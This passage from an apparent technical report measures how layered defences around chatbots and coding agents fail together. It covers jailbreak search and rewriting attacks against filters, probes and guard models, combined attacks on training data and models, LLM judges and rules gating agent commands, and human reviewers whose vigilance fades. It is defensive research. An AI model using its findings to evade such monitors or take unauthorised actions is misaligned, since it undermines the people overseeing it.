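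The framework covers two situations. In the first, poisoning the training data can make the finished model easier to attack, for instance by increasing how much it memorises. In the second, one attack on the finished model can yield information that improves another. The tester compares what the first attack changes with what the second depends on. If the first attack changes a factor in a way that helps the second, the framework predicts collusion.

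Duddu and colleagues tested five pairs that earlier research had not explored. The table gives one result for each.

| First attack | Second attack and its measure | Second attack alone | After the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Inferring the make-up of the training data, accuracy | 70% | 98–99% |
| Reconstructing training records | Inferring the make-up of the training data, accuracy | 63% | 88% |
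| Reconstructing training records | Inferring a sensitive attribute, score where 50% is guessing | 69% | 74% |
| Reconstructing training records | Membership inference, share of training records identified | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Poisoning | Model theft, agreement between copy and original | 67% | 40% |

Model theft has a large effect. For example, when the second attack had to tell whether men made up 45% or 55% of the people in a set of face photographs, a stolen copy of the model turned an unreliable guess into a nearly certain answer. The membership result is much weaker, because on the other dataset tested the rate rose only from 2.5% to 2.8%, or about three more records in 1,000, and it fell back when the attacker used more reconstructed data.

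Poisoning made model theft less effective, as the framework had predicted. But it also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, so there was less worth stealing, and an owner would probably have noticed. The result therefore says little about subtle poisoning. (The paper's text gives far smaller amounts of poisoned data than its results table, apparently because it writes fractions as percentages.)

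These experiments show that separate tests can underestimate the danger, but the models had no defences, so the results don't show how often collusion would beat a stack. A hospital might find that its classifier reveals little about its patients when tested directly, and decide that it doesn't need protection against model theft. If a thief can use a stolen copy to learn about the patients, that decision also weakens their privacy.

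The threat model has to allow for attackers who collude. A company might list a data supplier and a paying customer as separate attackers, each with limited access, and overlook what they could do together. An attacker doesn't need to collude, though, if they already have the access a partner would provide, such as a copy of the model's weights.

Five kinds of attack give 20 ordered pairs, too many for most testers to run against every version of a stack. Testers can use the framework to help choose among them, although Duddu and colleagues describe it as a heuristic based on correlations. For each chosen pair, the tester runs the second attack alone and then again after the first, with the full stack in place both times. The separate run matters because one attack can make another look harmless, as happened in the OWASP study when some probes used up the rate limit.

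If the stack stops the first attack, the tester can still give the second attacker the information the first would have produced. This shows how much of the stack's protection depends on stopping the first attack.

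## Measuring whether layers fail together under attack

Attacking the full stack shows how many attacks get through, but not whether the layers stop different attacks or the same ones. An owner deciding whether to pay for another layer needs to know both. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both for seven layers around a language model in a study they published in August 2026. Their November revision reversed one of the original findings.

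### From correlation to joint misses

Multiplying two layers' miss rates leaves out the correlation, ρ, between their misses. Adding the covariance of the misses corrects this:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

If each layer misses 10% of inputs, the product of their miss rates is 1% and the square root term is 9%. A correlation of 0.4 then gives a joint miss rate of 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.6%, more than four times the rate expected if the layers failed independently.

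Guessing how strongly the layers' failures are correlated doesn't help much. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, estimates its stack's attack success rate by interpolating between independent and completely overlapping failures. The estimate is 0.8% with an assumed correlation of 0.3 and 8.2% with 0.7, and both are labelled realistic in the paper's table. An owner who accepts a success rate of at most 5% would approve the stack at 0.3 but reject it at 0.7.

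The formula also covers only two layers. With three or more, even knowing the exact correlation between every pair doesn't determine the joint miss rate. Suppose three layers each miss half of all inputs and no two are correlated. If the third layer misses exactly the inputs on which the first two agree, a quarter of all inputs get past all three. If it misses exactly those on which the first two disagree, no inputs get past all three.

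### Three questions that sound alike

"Do the layers fail together?" can mean three things. In the table, a request is what the attacker wants, and a prompt is the wording they use to get it.

| Measure | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Request overlap | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each layer? | Attack each layer separately and compare which requests succeed |
| Prompt overlap | Do two layers fail on the same prompt? | Run every layer on the same prompts |
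| Stack result | What gets through all the layers at once? | Attack the assembled stack |

An attacker might want another customer's order records from a chatbot with two filters. One wording of the request gets past filter A, and a different wording gets past filter B. The request overlap is complete because the attacker can get the request past each filter, but the prompt overlap is zero because neither wording gets past both. An attack on the two filters together might find a third wording that gets past both, but we can't tell from either overlap whether it would.

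The stack result can't replace the other results either. If the attack on both filters fails, the tester still doesn't know whether only one of them stopped it.

The formula needs the correlation between layers on the same inputs, called prompt overlap. In the August version of their paper, Alotaibi and Ahmed used correlations from layers that were attacked separately. The November version distinguishes the two kinds of correlation.

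### Seven layers around two older models

The layers ran in this order:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing improbable stretches of text |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks prompts whose text has unusual surface features |
| Middle probe | A small classifier that reads the model's activations halfway through the network |
| Early probe | The same, nearer the start of the network |
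| Guard model | A separate 8-billion-parameter model that classifies both prompts and answers |
| Priming prompt | Adds text that makes the model readier to refuse |
| Perturbation vote | Runs the model on four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority |

Alotaibi and Ahmed put these layers around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two open models from 2023. Vicuna refuses less readily than Llama-2, and the results below are for Vicuna unless otherwise noted. The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs each one with a similar harmless request.

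The main attack was an automated search for fluent prompts. It accounted for the layer being attacked and tried about 720 candidates per request, starting from prompts that had already worked against the undefended model. Three repeats gave 300 attempts per layer. An automated grader labelled answers as harmful or not, but sometimes gave the same answer a different label when run again.

### How strength depends on the attack

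The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried a fixed string of odd-looking text, but none of the 100 fluent prompts. A tester who tried only the first set would have called the filter a complete defence.

The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain wording but none of the fluent prompts. Only the guard model was effective against all three types, blocking 96% to 98% of each.

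Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second family of attacks, in which another language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. These attacks tried only about 24 candidates per request, a thirtieth as many as the first family. The table gives the attack success rate for each layer alone and that layer's false refusals on the 100 harmless requests.

| Layer | Search for fluent prompts | Rewriting by another model | False refusals |
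|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |

The smaller budget is enough to explain why the second family did worse almost everywhere, but not why it did six times better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard detects the framing the search puts around a request, whereas the rewriting model changes the request itself so it looks harmless.

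An owner who had tested only the first family of attacks would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt, which was the strongest layer against the second family. An attacker with access to both families would get past the guard on 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%, because the two families mostly succeeded on different requests.

A layer's effect also depends on the model it protects. On the same prompts, the perturbation vote cut the attack success rate from 76% to 54% with Vicuna, but with Llama-2 the rate was 15% without the vote and 17% with it. Separate searches for attack prompts made the vote look harmful on Llama-2, because the success rate was 50% with the vote and 15% without it. Most of that difference came from the prompts. The search against the vote happened to find stronger ones, which also succeeded against the undefended model 42% of the time. To measure what a layer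 does, a tester has to compare results with and without it on the same prompts.

### The control with no defence present

Request overlap looked high at first. Correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard model. These correlations do not necessarily mean that the layers share blind spots.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked that conclusion by comparing repeated attacks on the undefended model that differed only in the search's random choices. Success on individual requests correlated between runs at 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.620. The undefended model had no layers, so none of this correlation can come from layers failing together.

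A pair's correlation is evidence about the layers only if it exceeds the control value of 0.620. The two probes were the most closely correlated pair, at 0.646. The difference of 0.026 is about a quarter of the spread among the three control values, and the typical margin of error on a pair's correlation was much wider than that spread. Four other pairs were slightly above the control and ten were below it. The test therefore could not distinguish any pair of layers from two runs of the same attack with no defence in place.

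The result depended heavily on the number of repeats. After two repeats, no pair exceeded the control. The third repeat lowered the control by 0.038, which put five pairs above it. The August version used a single run and no control.

The layers' failures still have correlations near 0.6, whereas independent layers would have a correlation near zero. The attack beat one probe on 75% of requests and the other on 73%. If the probes failed independently, it would have beaten both on about 55%, but it beat both on 67%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.646. The control shows only that we can't attribute the overlap to the pairing of these particular layers.

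Much of the correlation between layers' failures comes from differences in how hard the requests are to stop. Suppose each of two layers fails on 90% of one half of the requests and 10% of the other half, and the layers fail independently within each half. Each layer then fails on 50% of requests overall, but both fail on 41%, rather than the 25% expected if their failures were independent overall. The correlation is 0.64, even though the layers share no weakness. Yang points to research from the 1980s that found this effect between independently written pieces of software.

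Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the effect of request difficulty by adjusting for how often each request had succeeded against the undefended model. The average correlation of the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, the same adjustment removed only 34%, so difficulty matters more for some models than others. An attack that gets past both layers does the same damage whatever caused the overlap.

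Pairs that include the guard model look very different, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Those figures seem to promise independence, but they mostly reflect how rarely the guard failed. Unequal failure rates cap the correlation between two layers at

ρ_max = √( p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₂(1 − p₁)) ),

where p₁ is the lower failure rate. The attack beat the guard on 3% of requests and the likelihood filter on 72%, which puts the ceiling at 0.11. The measured correlation for that pair was also 0.11. So nearly every request that beat the guard also beat the filter, and a number that looks like independence means almost complete overlap.

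### Failing on the same prompt

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each layer and one against the undefended model. They then ran every layer once on each of the 800 prompts.

The likelihood filter and the early probe agreed perfectly, with a correlation of 1.000, because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on whatever the model answered. Their agreement shows only that both thresholds were too loose to stop these attacks.

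Comparing each layer with the undefended model on the same prompts solves this problem. A correlation of 1.000 means the layer changed no outcomes. The anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts and had a correlation of 0.98, the middle probe blocked 30 and had a correlation of 0.94, and the guard model blocked 786 and had a correlation of 0.07.

These comparisons also made most of the pair correlations redundant. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the correlation between the two layers was within 0.04 of the lower of their correlations with the undefended model. The exceptions were the three pairs in which both layers changed what the model produced, where the difference was at most 0.055.

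A high block rate doesn't mean that a layer adds much protection either. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its correlation with the undefended model was 0.965, so nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.52, so many of those prompts would have succeeded without it. A buyer who compared only block rates would have chosen the probe, even though the filter added more protection.

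### Predictions against the assembled stack

The tester can attack each layer separately and count the requests that get past all of them. This composition estimate accounts for overlap between layers, so it should be more accurate than multiplying the layers' individual bypass rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared it with direct attacks on the assembled layers.

| Layers | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single layer |
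|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter, anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Middle probe, early probe | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe, priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter, perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six-layer stack let through 57% of requests, compared with a predicted 47%. Adding five layers to the best one cut the attack success rate by seven percentage points, not the predicted 17. None of the four pairs of layers did better than its stronger member alone. Warren He and colleagues had already found that combining weak defences for image classifiers did not produce a strong one.

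Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given a much worse estimate of 14%, a quarter of the measured figure. Each rate already reflects the requests that the undefended model resists by itself, so multiplying them counts the model's own resistance six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers, but the randomness of the attack may explain much of it. The estimate counts a request only if six separate searches all succeeded on it, while the attack on the stack has to succeed only once. In their control, two runs against the undefended model each succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so both would succeed on about 67%. The method would therefore predict a rate seven points too low for a system with no defences. The gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points.

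A tester can measure this bias by running each request without defences as many times as the stack has layers, then finding the share of requests on which every run succeeds. If that share is well below the success rate of a single undefended run, the estimate for the stack is probably too low for the same reason.

The August version had found an error in the opposite direction. The estimate for the six layers was 19%, but the direct attack on the assembled stack failed on all 100 requests, so Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded at the time that such estimates were too cautious.

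The result reversed partly because the stack itself had changed. In August, they had set the filters' thresholds on the same harmless prompts they used to measure false refusals. This made the anomaly filter much stricter, and the attack beat it only 35% of the time. When they reset the thresholds on outside data, the figure rose to 64%. The August attack had also found no prompt that all six layers would accept. That 0% could equally mean that the stack was strong or that the search was too weak, so an owner who relied on it to deploy the stack would have been taking a large risk.

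Stacking defences can work better when each layer stops a good share of the attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with the same 100 harmful requests. One prompt classifier reduced attack success by 54% and another by 80%. Together they reduced it by 87%, and adding a third classifier brought the reduction to 94%. If the three had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 97%, with roughly half as many successful attacks as in the actual test. These figures are averages over five attacks and two models, so the comparison is rough.

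Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well against undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. Their 94% was therefore measured against attacks that weren't designed to beat that combination. They also picked the best defences at each stage before combining stages, a shortcut that could miss two mediocre defences that work well together.

### False refusals in the assembled stack

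False refusals rose far more than the separate tests suggested. When the seven layers were tested one at a time, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused in at least one test. The assembled stack refused 83, including the same 60 and another 23 that had not been refused in any of the separate tests.

The attack's randomness can't explain this gap, because the harmless requests involve no search and all three repeats gave the same result. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the perturbation vote garbles the text, so these two layers do more than block or pass a prompt. Each changes what the other layers act on, so the model can refuse a request with both in place that it would have answered with either one alone. The probes then read the activations of a model that is already behaving differently.

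The formula for independent refusals gives 81%, close to the measured 83%, but only by coincidence. The layers' separate refusals overlap heavily, which lowers the total to 60%, and interactions between the layers raise it again. On a different set of 400 harmless requests that sound dangerous, testing the layers separately gave a predicted refusal rate of 90%, but the stack refused 398.

Removing the guard model barely changed how often harmless requests were refused. The other six layers refused 82% of them and let 57% of the attacks succeed, while the guard by itself refused 26% and let 3% succeed. Against the search for fluent prompts, keeping only the guard would have been the sensible choice. That choice is harder to justify given the rewriting attack, which got past the guard 19% of the time.

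Ordinary customers would face a refusal rate below 83%, because the harmless requests in JailbreakBench closely resemble the harmful ones and the thresholds were not set for them. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, but at that threshold the system refused 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests.

Not every large stack refuses most borderline requests. Luo and Han combined two prompt classifiers, a reminder added to the prompt and three classifiers of the finished answer. On two small models from a newer generation, this stack refused about 8% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the models alone refused none. The requests differ from JailbreakBench's, so the 8% and the 83% aren't strictly comparable, but a system with six components can clearly still be usable.

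### What the older models and the strong guard hide

The full stack, including the guard model, failed on seven of 300 attempts, and the guard alone failed on nine. A difference of two is too small to show whether the other six layers add any protection. They might stop a fifth of the attempts that get past the guard, or none. The composition estimate of five failures is just as uninformative, because any method that predicts a number near zero would look accurate here.

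Llama-2 is hard to assess throughout the test because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even when the model was undefended. The three control correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which vary too much to show whether any pair of layers is more correlated than the control. After two repeats, the control was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the third repeat revealed how unstable the control was. The full stack blocked all 300 attack attempts, but it also refused every harmless request, which made the model unusable.

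One comparison on Llama-2 did show a clear difference: without the guard, the stack let through 6.3% of requests rather than the predicted 1.3%. The priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five layers added no visible protection. The prediction was bound to be low, since two undefended runs that each succeed on 15% of requests would both succeed on only about 6%.

Measuring whether layers fail together requires layers that fail fairly often, so researchers tend to use weaker models. Almost none of Luo and Han's attacks succeeded on leading commercial models, so they ran their main tests on older ones, and the results may not carry over to the leading models. In Vicuna, neither probe stopped any of the fluent prompts that the search had aimed at it, so the test couldn't establish whether a probe works well alongside a separate classifier.

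*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives some reason to think that layers of different kinds are less likely to fail together. It combined a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a small separate classifier. On jailbreak attempts, the scores from the probe and the classifier were less correlated than the scores from two separate classifiers. The combination also resisted attacks better than a set of separate classifiers that took more compute to run. The correlation measures how similarly two layers rank the attempts, not whether they miss the same ones, so it can't be used in the formula for joint misses.

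Both of Alotaibi and Ahmed's attack families also work within a single message. Their figures don't cover attackers who build up to a request over a long conversation or instructions planted in a document.

For the guard model, a tester may not need a weaker target. The rewriting attack got past the guard on 58 of 300 attempts, while the search did so on only nine. A similar attack on the assembled stack would produce enough guard failures to show whether the other layers catch what the guard misses.

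## Measuring what rules and model judges add to each other

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layers that protect a chatbot, while Yang studied gates that check an agent's proposed actions, such as shell commands and database queries. Yang tested whether fixed rules and language-model judges miss the same actions that should be blocked. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should be blocked. No attacker adapted to the layers, so the results don't measure how well they would stop someone who searches for an action that every layer misses.

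### The layers and their verdicts

The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns from the open-source software that Yang described in *AgentTrust* (2026). The four judges are chat models, namely OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each layer reads the proposed action and returns one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" holds it for a human.

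Each action came with a written description, which Yang hid from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer. On one collection of 87 dangerous actions, an extra judge from DeepSeek failed to block seven when the descriptions were hidden but blocked all 87 when it could see them. Testers who leave such words visible are partly measuring how well the judge reads them.

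### The equivalent number of layers

Yang converts a stack's joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For two layers, this is the square root of their product. In other words, n independent layers that each missed a share g would let through as much as the real stack does.

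Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 1.1%, or six actions. They both missed 29, or 5.2%, so

n = ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

The second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer.

The rules missed 75 actions, or 13.4%. Paired with Opus, they have a geometric mean of √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119. Both missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, so

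n = ln 0.0125 ÷ ln 0.119 ≈ 2.1.

This is slightly more than two layers because independent misses would have let about eight actions through.

The value of n can't be read without its floor, the value it takes if every action that beats the best layer also beats the others:

floor = ln(lowest separate miss rate) ÷ ln(g).

The floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates, and it rises as the gap between those rates grows. It is 1.00 for Haiku with Opus and 1.06 for the rules with Opus, so the difference between those pairs is real.

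A study of human reviewers and a classifier shows how misleading n can be without the floor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for permission. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, while Anthropic's classifier stopped 937. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so 110 got past both. This gives n ≈ 1.92, which is close to the value for two independent layers but only slightly above the floor of 1.88. If the misses had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

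### Rules with a judge, and judges with each other

Yang calculated n twice, because it is unclear whether a "review" verdict should count as a catch or a miss.

| Stack | n if review is a catch | n if review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21–1.57 | 1.22–1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80–2.13 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

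One judge with the rules did better on this measure than four judges together. The bottom row is very uncertain because only two actions got past all five layers.

Buying the second judge from another company helped little. The DeepSeek judge's pairs with the other four scored between 1.26 and 1.43, about the same as pairs of Claude models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem with nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so a standard formula from survey sampling makes the nine votes worth

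9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Kohli's 2.2 isn't comparable with Yang's n, because Kohli's judges decided by majority vote, whereas any one of Yang's layers could stop an action.

Rules paired with a judge still scored higher than pairs of judges when Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions. In the original test, the provider had answered some Opus calls with a version Yang hadn't requested. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21 in the repeat, mostly because it used an older version. Counting review as a miss, pairs of judges scored 1.20 to 1.37, and rules with a judge scored 1.88 to 2.18.

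Combining rules with a judge had a smaller advantage over combining two judges on 558 risky code snippets written by another team. The rules missed 431 of the snippets, and each Claude judge missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is independence, rules with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19 on the snippets. The advantage of mixing rules and judges therefore varies with the actions tested.

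### Accuracy alone does not predict added value

An owner choosing another layer needs to know how many of the current stack's misses it would catch. Yang measured this for each of the four stacks that contain three of the four judges. The table adds up the results, so the same action can be counted more than once. It counts review as a miss.

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Misses it caught, four stacks combined |
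|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with extra cloud patterns | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge have similar miss rates, but the rules caught about four times as many of the actions that the three-judge stacks missed. For example, of the 32 actions that got past all three Claude judges, the rules caught 28 and GPT-5.5 caught 13. If sending an action to review counts as a catch, the gap is smaller. The rules then catch 31 misses across all stacks and the fourth judge catches 21, and most of the rules' 31 come from the one stack without GPT-5.5.

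The extra patterns, written for cloud systems, cut the rules' misses by 20% but caught nothing that any of the three-judge stacks had missed. Nearly all the improvement was on one collection, where all four judges already caught every additional action the patterns caught. An earlier test in Yang's second *AgentTrust* report (2026) suggests why. The patterns raised the rules' accuracy on cloud identity and secrets from 40% to 70%, but an Opus judge was already at least 96% accurate there. On database actions, the patterns left the rules' accuracy at 29%, compared with 86% for the judge.

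Yang's result comes from one set of patterns and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so other additions to a rule layer may do better. But it does show that a layer can become more accurate without improving the stack.

The extra patterns also lowered n on the collection where they helped. For the rules with Opus, it fell from 1.75 to 1.61, although the pair together missed exactly as many actions as before. The rules alone now missed a smaller share of actions, so the same joint result counted as fewer layers. An owner who chose layers by n alone would have rejected a harmless improvement. The number of newly caught actions is a better basis for choosing.

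### An independent layer can still be weak

The rules' 13.4% miss rate hides a large difference between Yang's three collections of actions.

| Collection | Dangerous actions | Missed by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Used to tune the rules | 129 | 8 (6.2%) |
| Written after the rules | 344 | 21 (6.1%) |
| Held out, mostly cloud and software-building systems | 87 | 46 (52.9%) |

The project's developers added some rules in response to the middle collection, which could have inflated the rules' measured performance on it. But when Yang used the older rules instead, the verdict changed on only one dangerous action that affected the result. The held-out collection is a harder test because the standard rules weren't written for those systems. Yang kept only the actions on which a human annotator agreed with the original label, so the correct answers were fairly clear.

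A layer that misses 53% of attacks lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are independent. On the middle collection, rules with a judge clearly beat two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons. On the held-out collection, they were ahead in only one of the 12, and nine reversed. Yang had planned to present the advantage of combining rules with a judge as a main finding but withdrew it after this check.

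Weak rules also cause false alarms. On the held-out collection, the rules returned something other than "allow" for 22.4% of harmless actions, compared with 2.1% on the middle collection. Some of these were only warnings, so the rate of false refusals would be lower. In Yang's June report, a stack built on the rules was about 78% accurate on the held-out actions, while the judge alone was about 85% accurate.

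The result also depends on how a system combines the rules' verdict with the judge's. An early version of AgentTrust sent every action that the rules hadn't blocked to a judge and kept the more severe verdict. This raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. In a later version, the judge could make a verdict stricter only when sufficiently confident. With Sonnet as the judge, this version cut misses on the middle collection from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%.

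Multiplying miss rates makes sense only if each layer sees every action and can block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that doesn't meet these conditions. Fixed rules let some actions, such as reading a file, skip the model judge, so the judge can't correct a rule that is too permissive. The judge has two stages, and the slower second stage can overturn a block by the first, so adding it made the combined defence less strict. False alarms fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, but misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

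### When a layer sends an action to a human

On the 560 dangerous actions, GPT-5.5 returned "review" 47 times, the rules three times and the Claude judges between two and 17 times each. Counting these verdicts differently changed five of Yang's conclusions.

| Result | Review is a catch | Review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation between GPT-5.5's misses and other judges' | 0.15–0.25 | At least 0.33 |
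| Comparisons in which rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| n for GPT-5.5 with one Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |

GPT-5.5 looks exceptionally accurate and unusually independent of the other judges when review counts as a catch, but much like them when review counts as a miss. Yang calls all five changes reversals, though most are changes in size rather than direction. GPT-5.5 still missed the fewest actions of any judge under the stricter count, but its lead over Opus shrank from 51 actions to six.

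An owner can choose a value between these extremes by estimating how often the reviewer stops a dangerous action. If the reviewer stops a share h of those sent for review,

miss rate = (actions let through + (1 − h) × actions sent for review) ÷ all dangerous actions.

GPT-5.5 let eight actions through and sent 47 for review. With a perfect reviewer, its miss rate would be 1.4%. If the reviewer stopped only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the rate would be 8.7%.

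A reviewer who saw only the escalated actions might do better than those testers, who had to approve a stream of routine commands. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also found that its users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company was making the case for its own classifier, but independent evidence also suggests that attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over seven months, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code itself, although the size of the submissions barely changed.

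When a human reviewer's attention is limited, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. The simulation had no human participants, and its result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, but it shows why an owner can't treat h as fixed. A layer that returns "review" more often may lower the value of every review.

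AgentTrust returns "review" when it can't reach the judge, so some "review" verdicts don't reflect any judgement about the action. This is a sensible precaution in deployment, but in a test that counts "review" as a catch, an offline judge would appear to catch every dangerous action sent to it. The tester should record these failures separately and check what happens to an action when no reviewer responds. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts down if no user is present.

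### Why the test did not establish independence

The four correlations between the rules' misses and the judges' were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The judges' misses were significantly correlated with each other in all six pairs. These results don't establish that the rules and judges fail independently, because there may have been too few joint misses to detect a correlation.

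Yang therefore ran an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any sizeable association. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge misses it, divided by the odds that they miss it when the judge catches it. A ratio of 1 means no association. To pass, a pair's whole 90% confidence interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2.

| Rules paired with | Actions both missed | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
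|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0.31–10.02 |
| Haiku | 9 | 0.56–2.32 |
| Opus | 7 | 0.37–1.79 |
| Sonnet | 10 | 0.36–1.35 |

No pair passed. Three had so few joint misses that they would have failed even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. With GPT-5.5, the data are consistent with anything from a helpful tendency for the two defences to miss different actions to a tenfold increase in the odds that they miss the same ones.

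An owner mainly needs to rule out high ratios, and the intervals for Opus and Sonnet stay below 2. This is encouraging, but the interpretation was made after the results were known and does not correct for testing four pairs. Counting review as a miss brought Sonnet's whole interval inside the limits, but the result no longer passed after correcting for the four tests.

Yang had also set an easier limit, a correlation below 0.30, taken from the August version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 with Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly associated, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Passing this test is therefore no evidence of independence, and Yang discarded it. Including a pair already known to be associated is a simple way to check whether a test is too easy.

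### Hard actions or a shared weakness

As with the chatbot layers, the judges may miss some of the same actions because those actions are hard to judge, rather than because the judges share a weakness. Replacing one judge with a different one might avoid a shared weakness, but the new judge would still have trouble with the hard actions.

To separate these causes, Yang scored each action's difficulty by counting how many layers outside the pair missed it. The judges missed more actions together than they would have if their misses were independent, and the table shows how much of that excess the difficulty score explained.

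| Layers used to score difficulty | Review is a catch | Review is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

The highest estimate is nearly double the lowest. Including the rules lowers the estimate because their misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge. Kohli scored difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and on the main dataset this score explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Dividing the items into finer groups raised the figure to 13.5%. None of these percentages can be taken as the true share. The unexplained remainder isn't evidence of a shared weakness, because a rough score leaves some of the difficulty unmeasured.

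Yang also tested whether disguised commands tend to fool two judges at once. Among actions of similar difficulty, two judges were less likely to both miss a disguised command than to both miss another action. That counts against disguise as the cause of shared misses, but the narrower of the two tests had few cases, with at most three shared misses of disguised commands for any pair of judges.

Another possible cause is that the text of an action doesn't contain enough information. Yang's June report gives the example of a command that reads a stored password. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief might both run it, so a layer that sees only the command can't tell them apart. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested five approval systems that decide from text. On one benchmark, 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks ended in harm with these systems, compared with 19.7% with no approval system. A system that also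 received a report of each command's observed effects reduced this to 6.7%.

A second benchmark paired dangerous tasks with similar-looking safe ones. With the report of effects, the same approver blocked 1.0% of the commands in the safe tasks, down from 61.8% without it, and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Nobody has tested such a report on the actions that Yang's judges missed together. If those misses also came from missing information, showing one existing judge what a command does could help more than adding another judge that reads the same text.

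## Sample sizes, repeated attempts and grading errors

The seven-layer stack around Llama-2 stopped all 300 attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed say they found no successful attack within their search budget, and don't claim an attack success rate of zero. They are right to be cautious, because a stack that fails on one attempt in 200 would still stop every attack in about 22% of tests this size.

### Zero successes in 300 attempts

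If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

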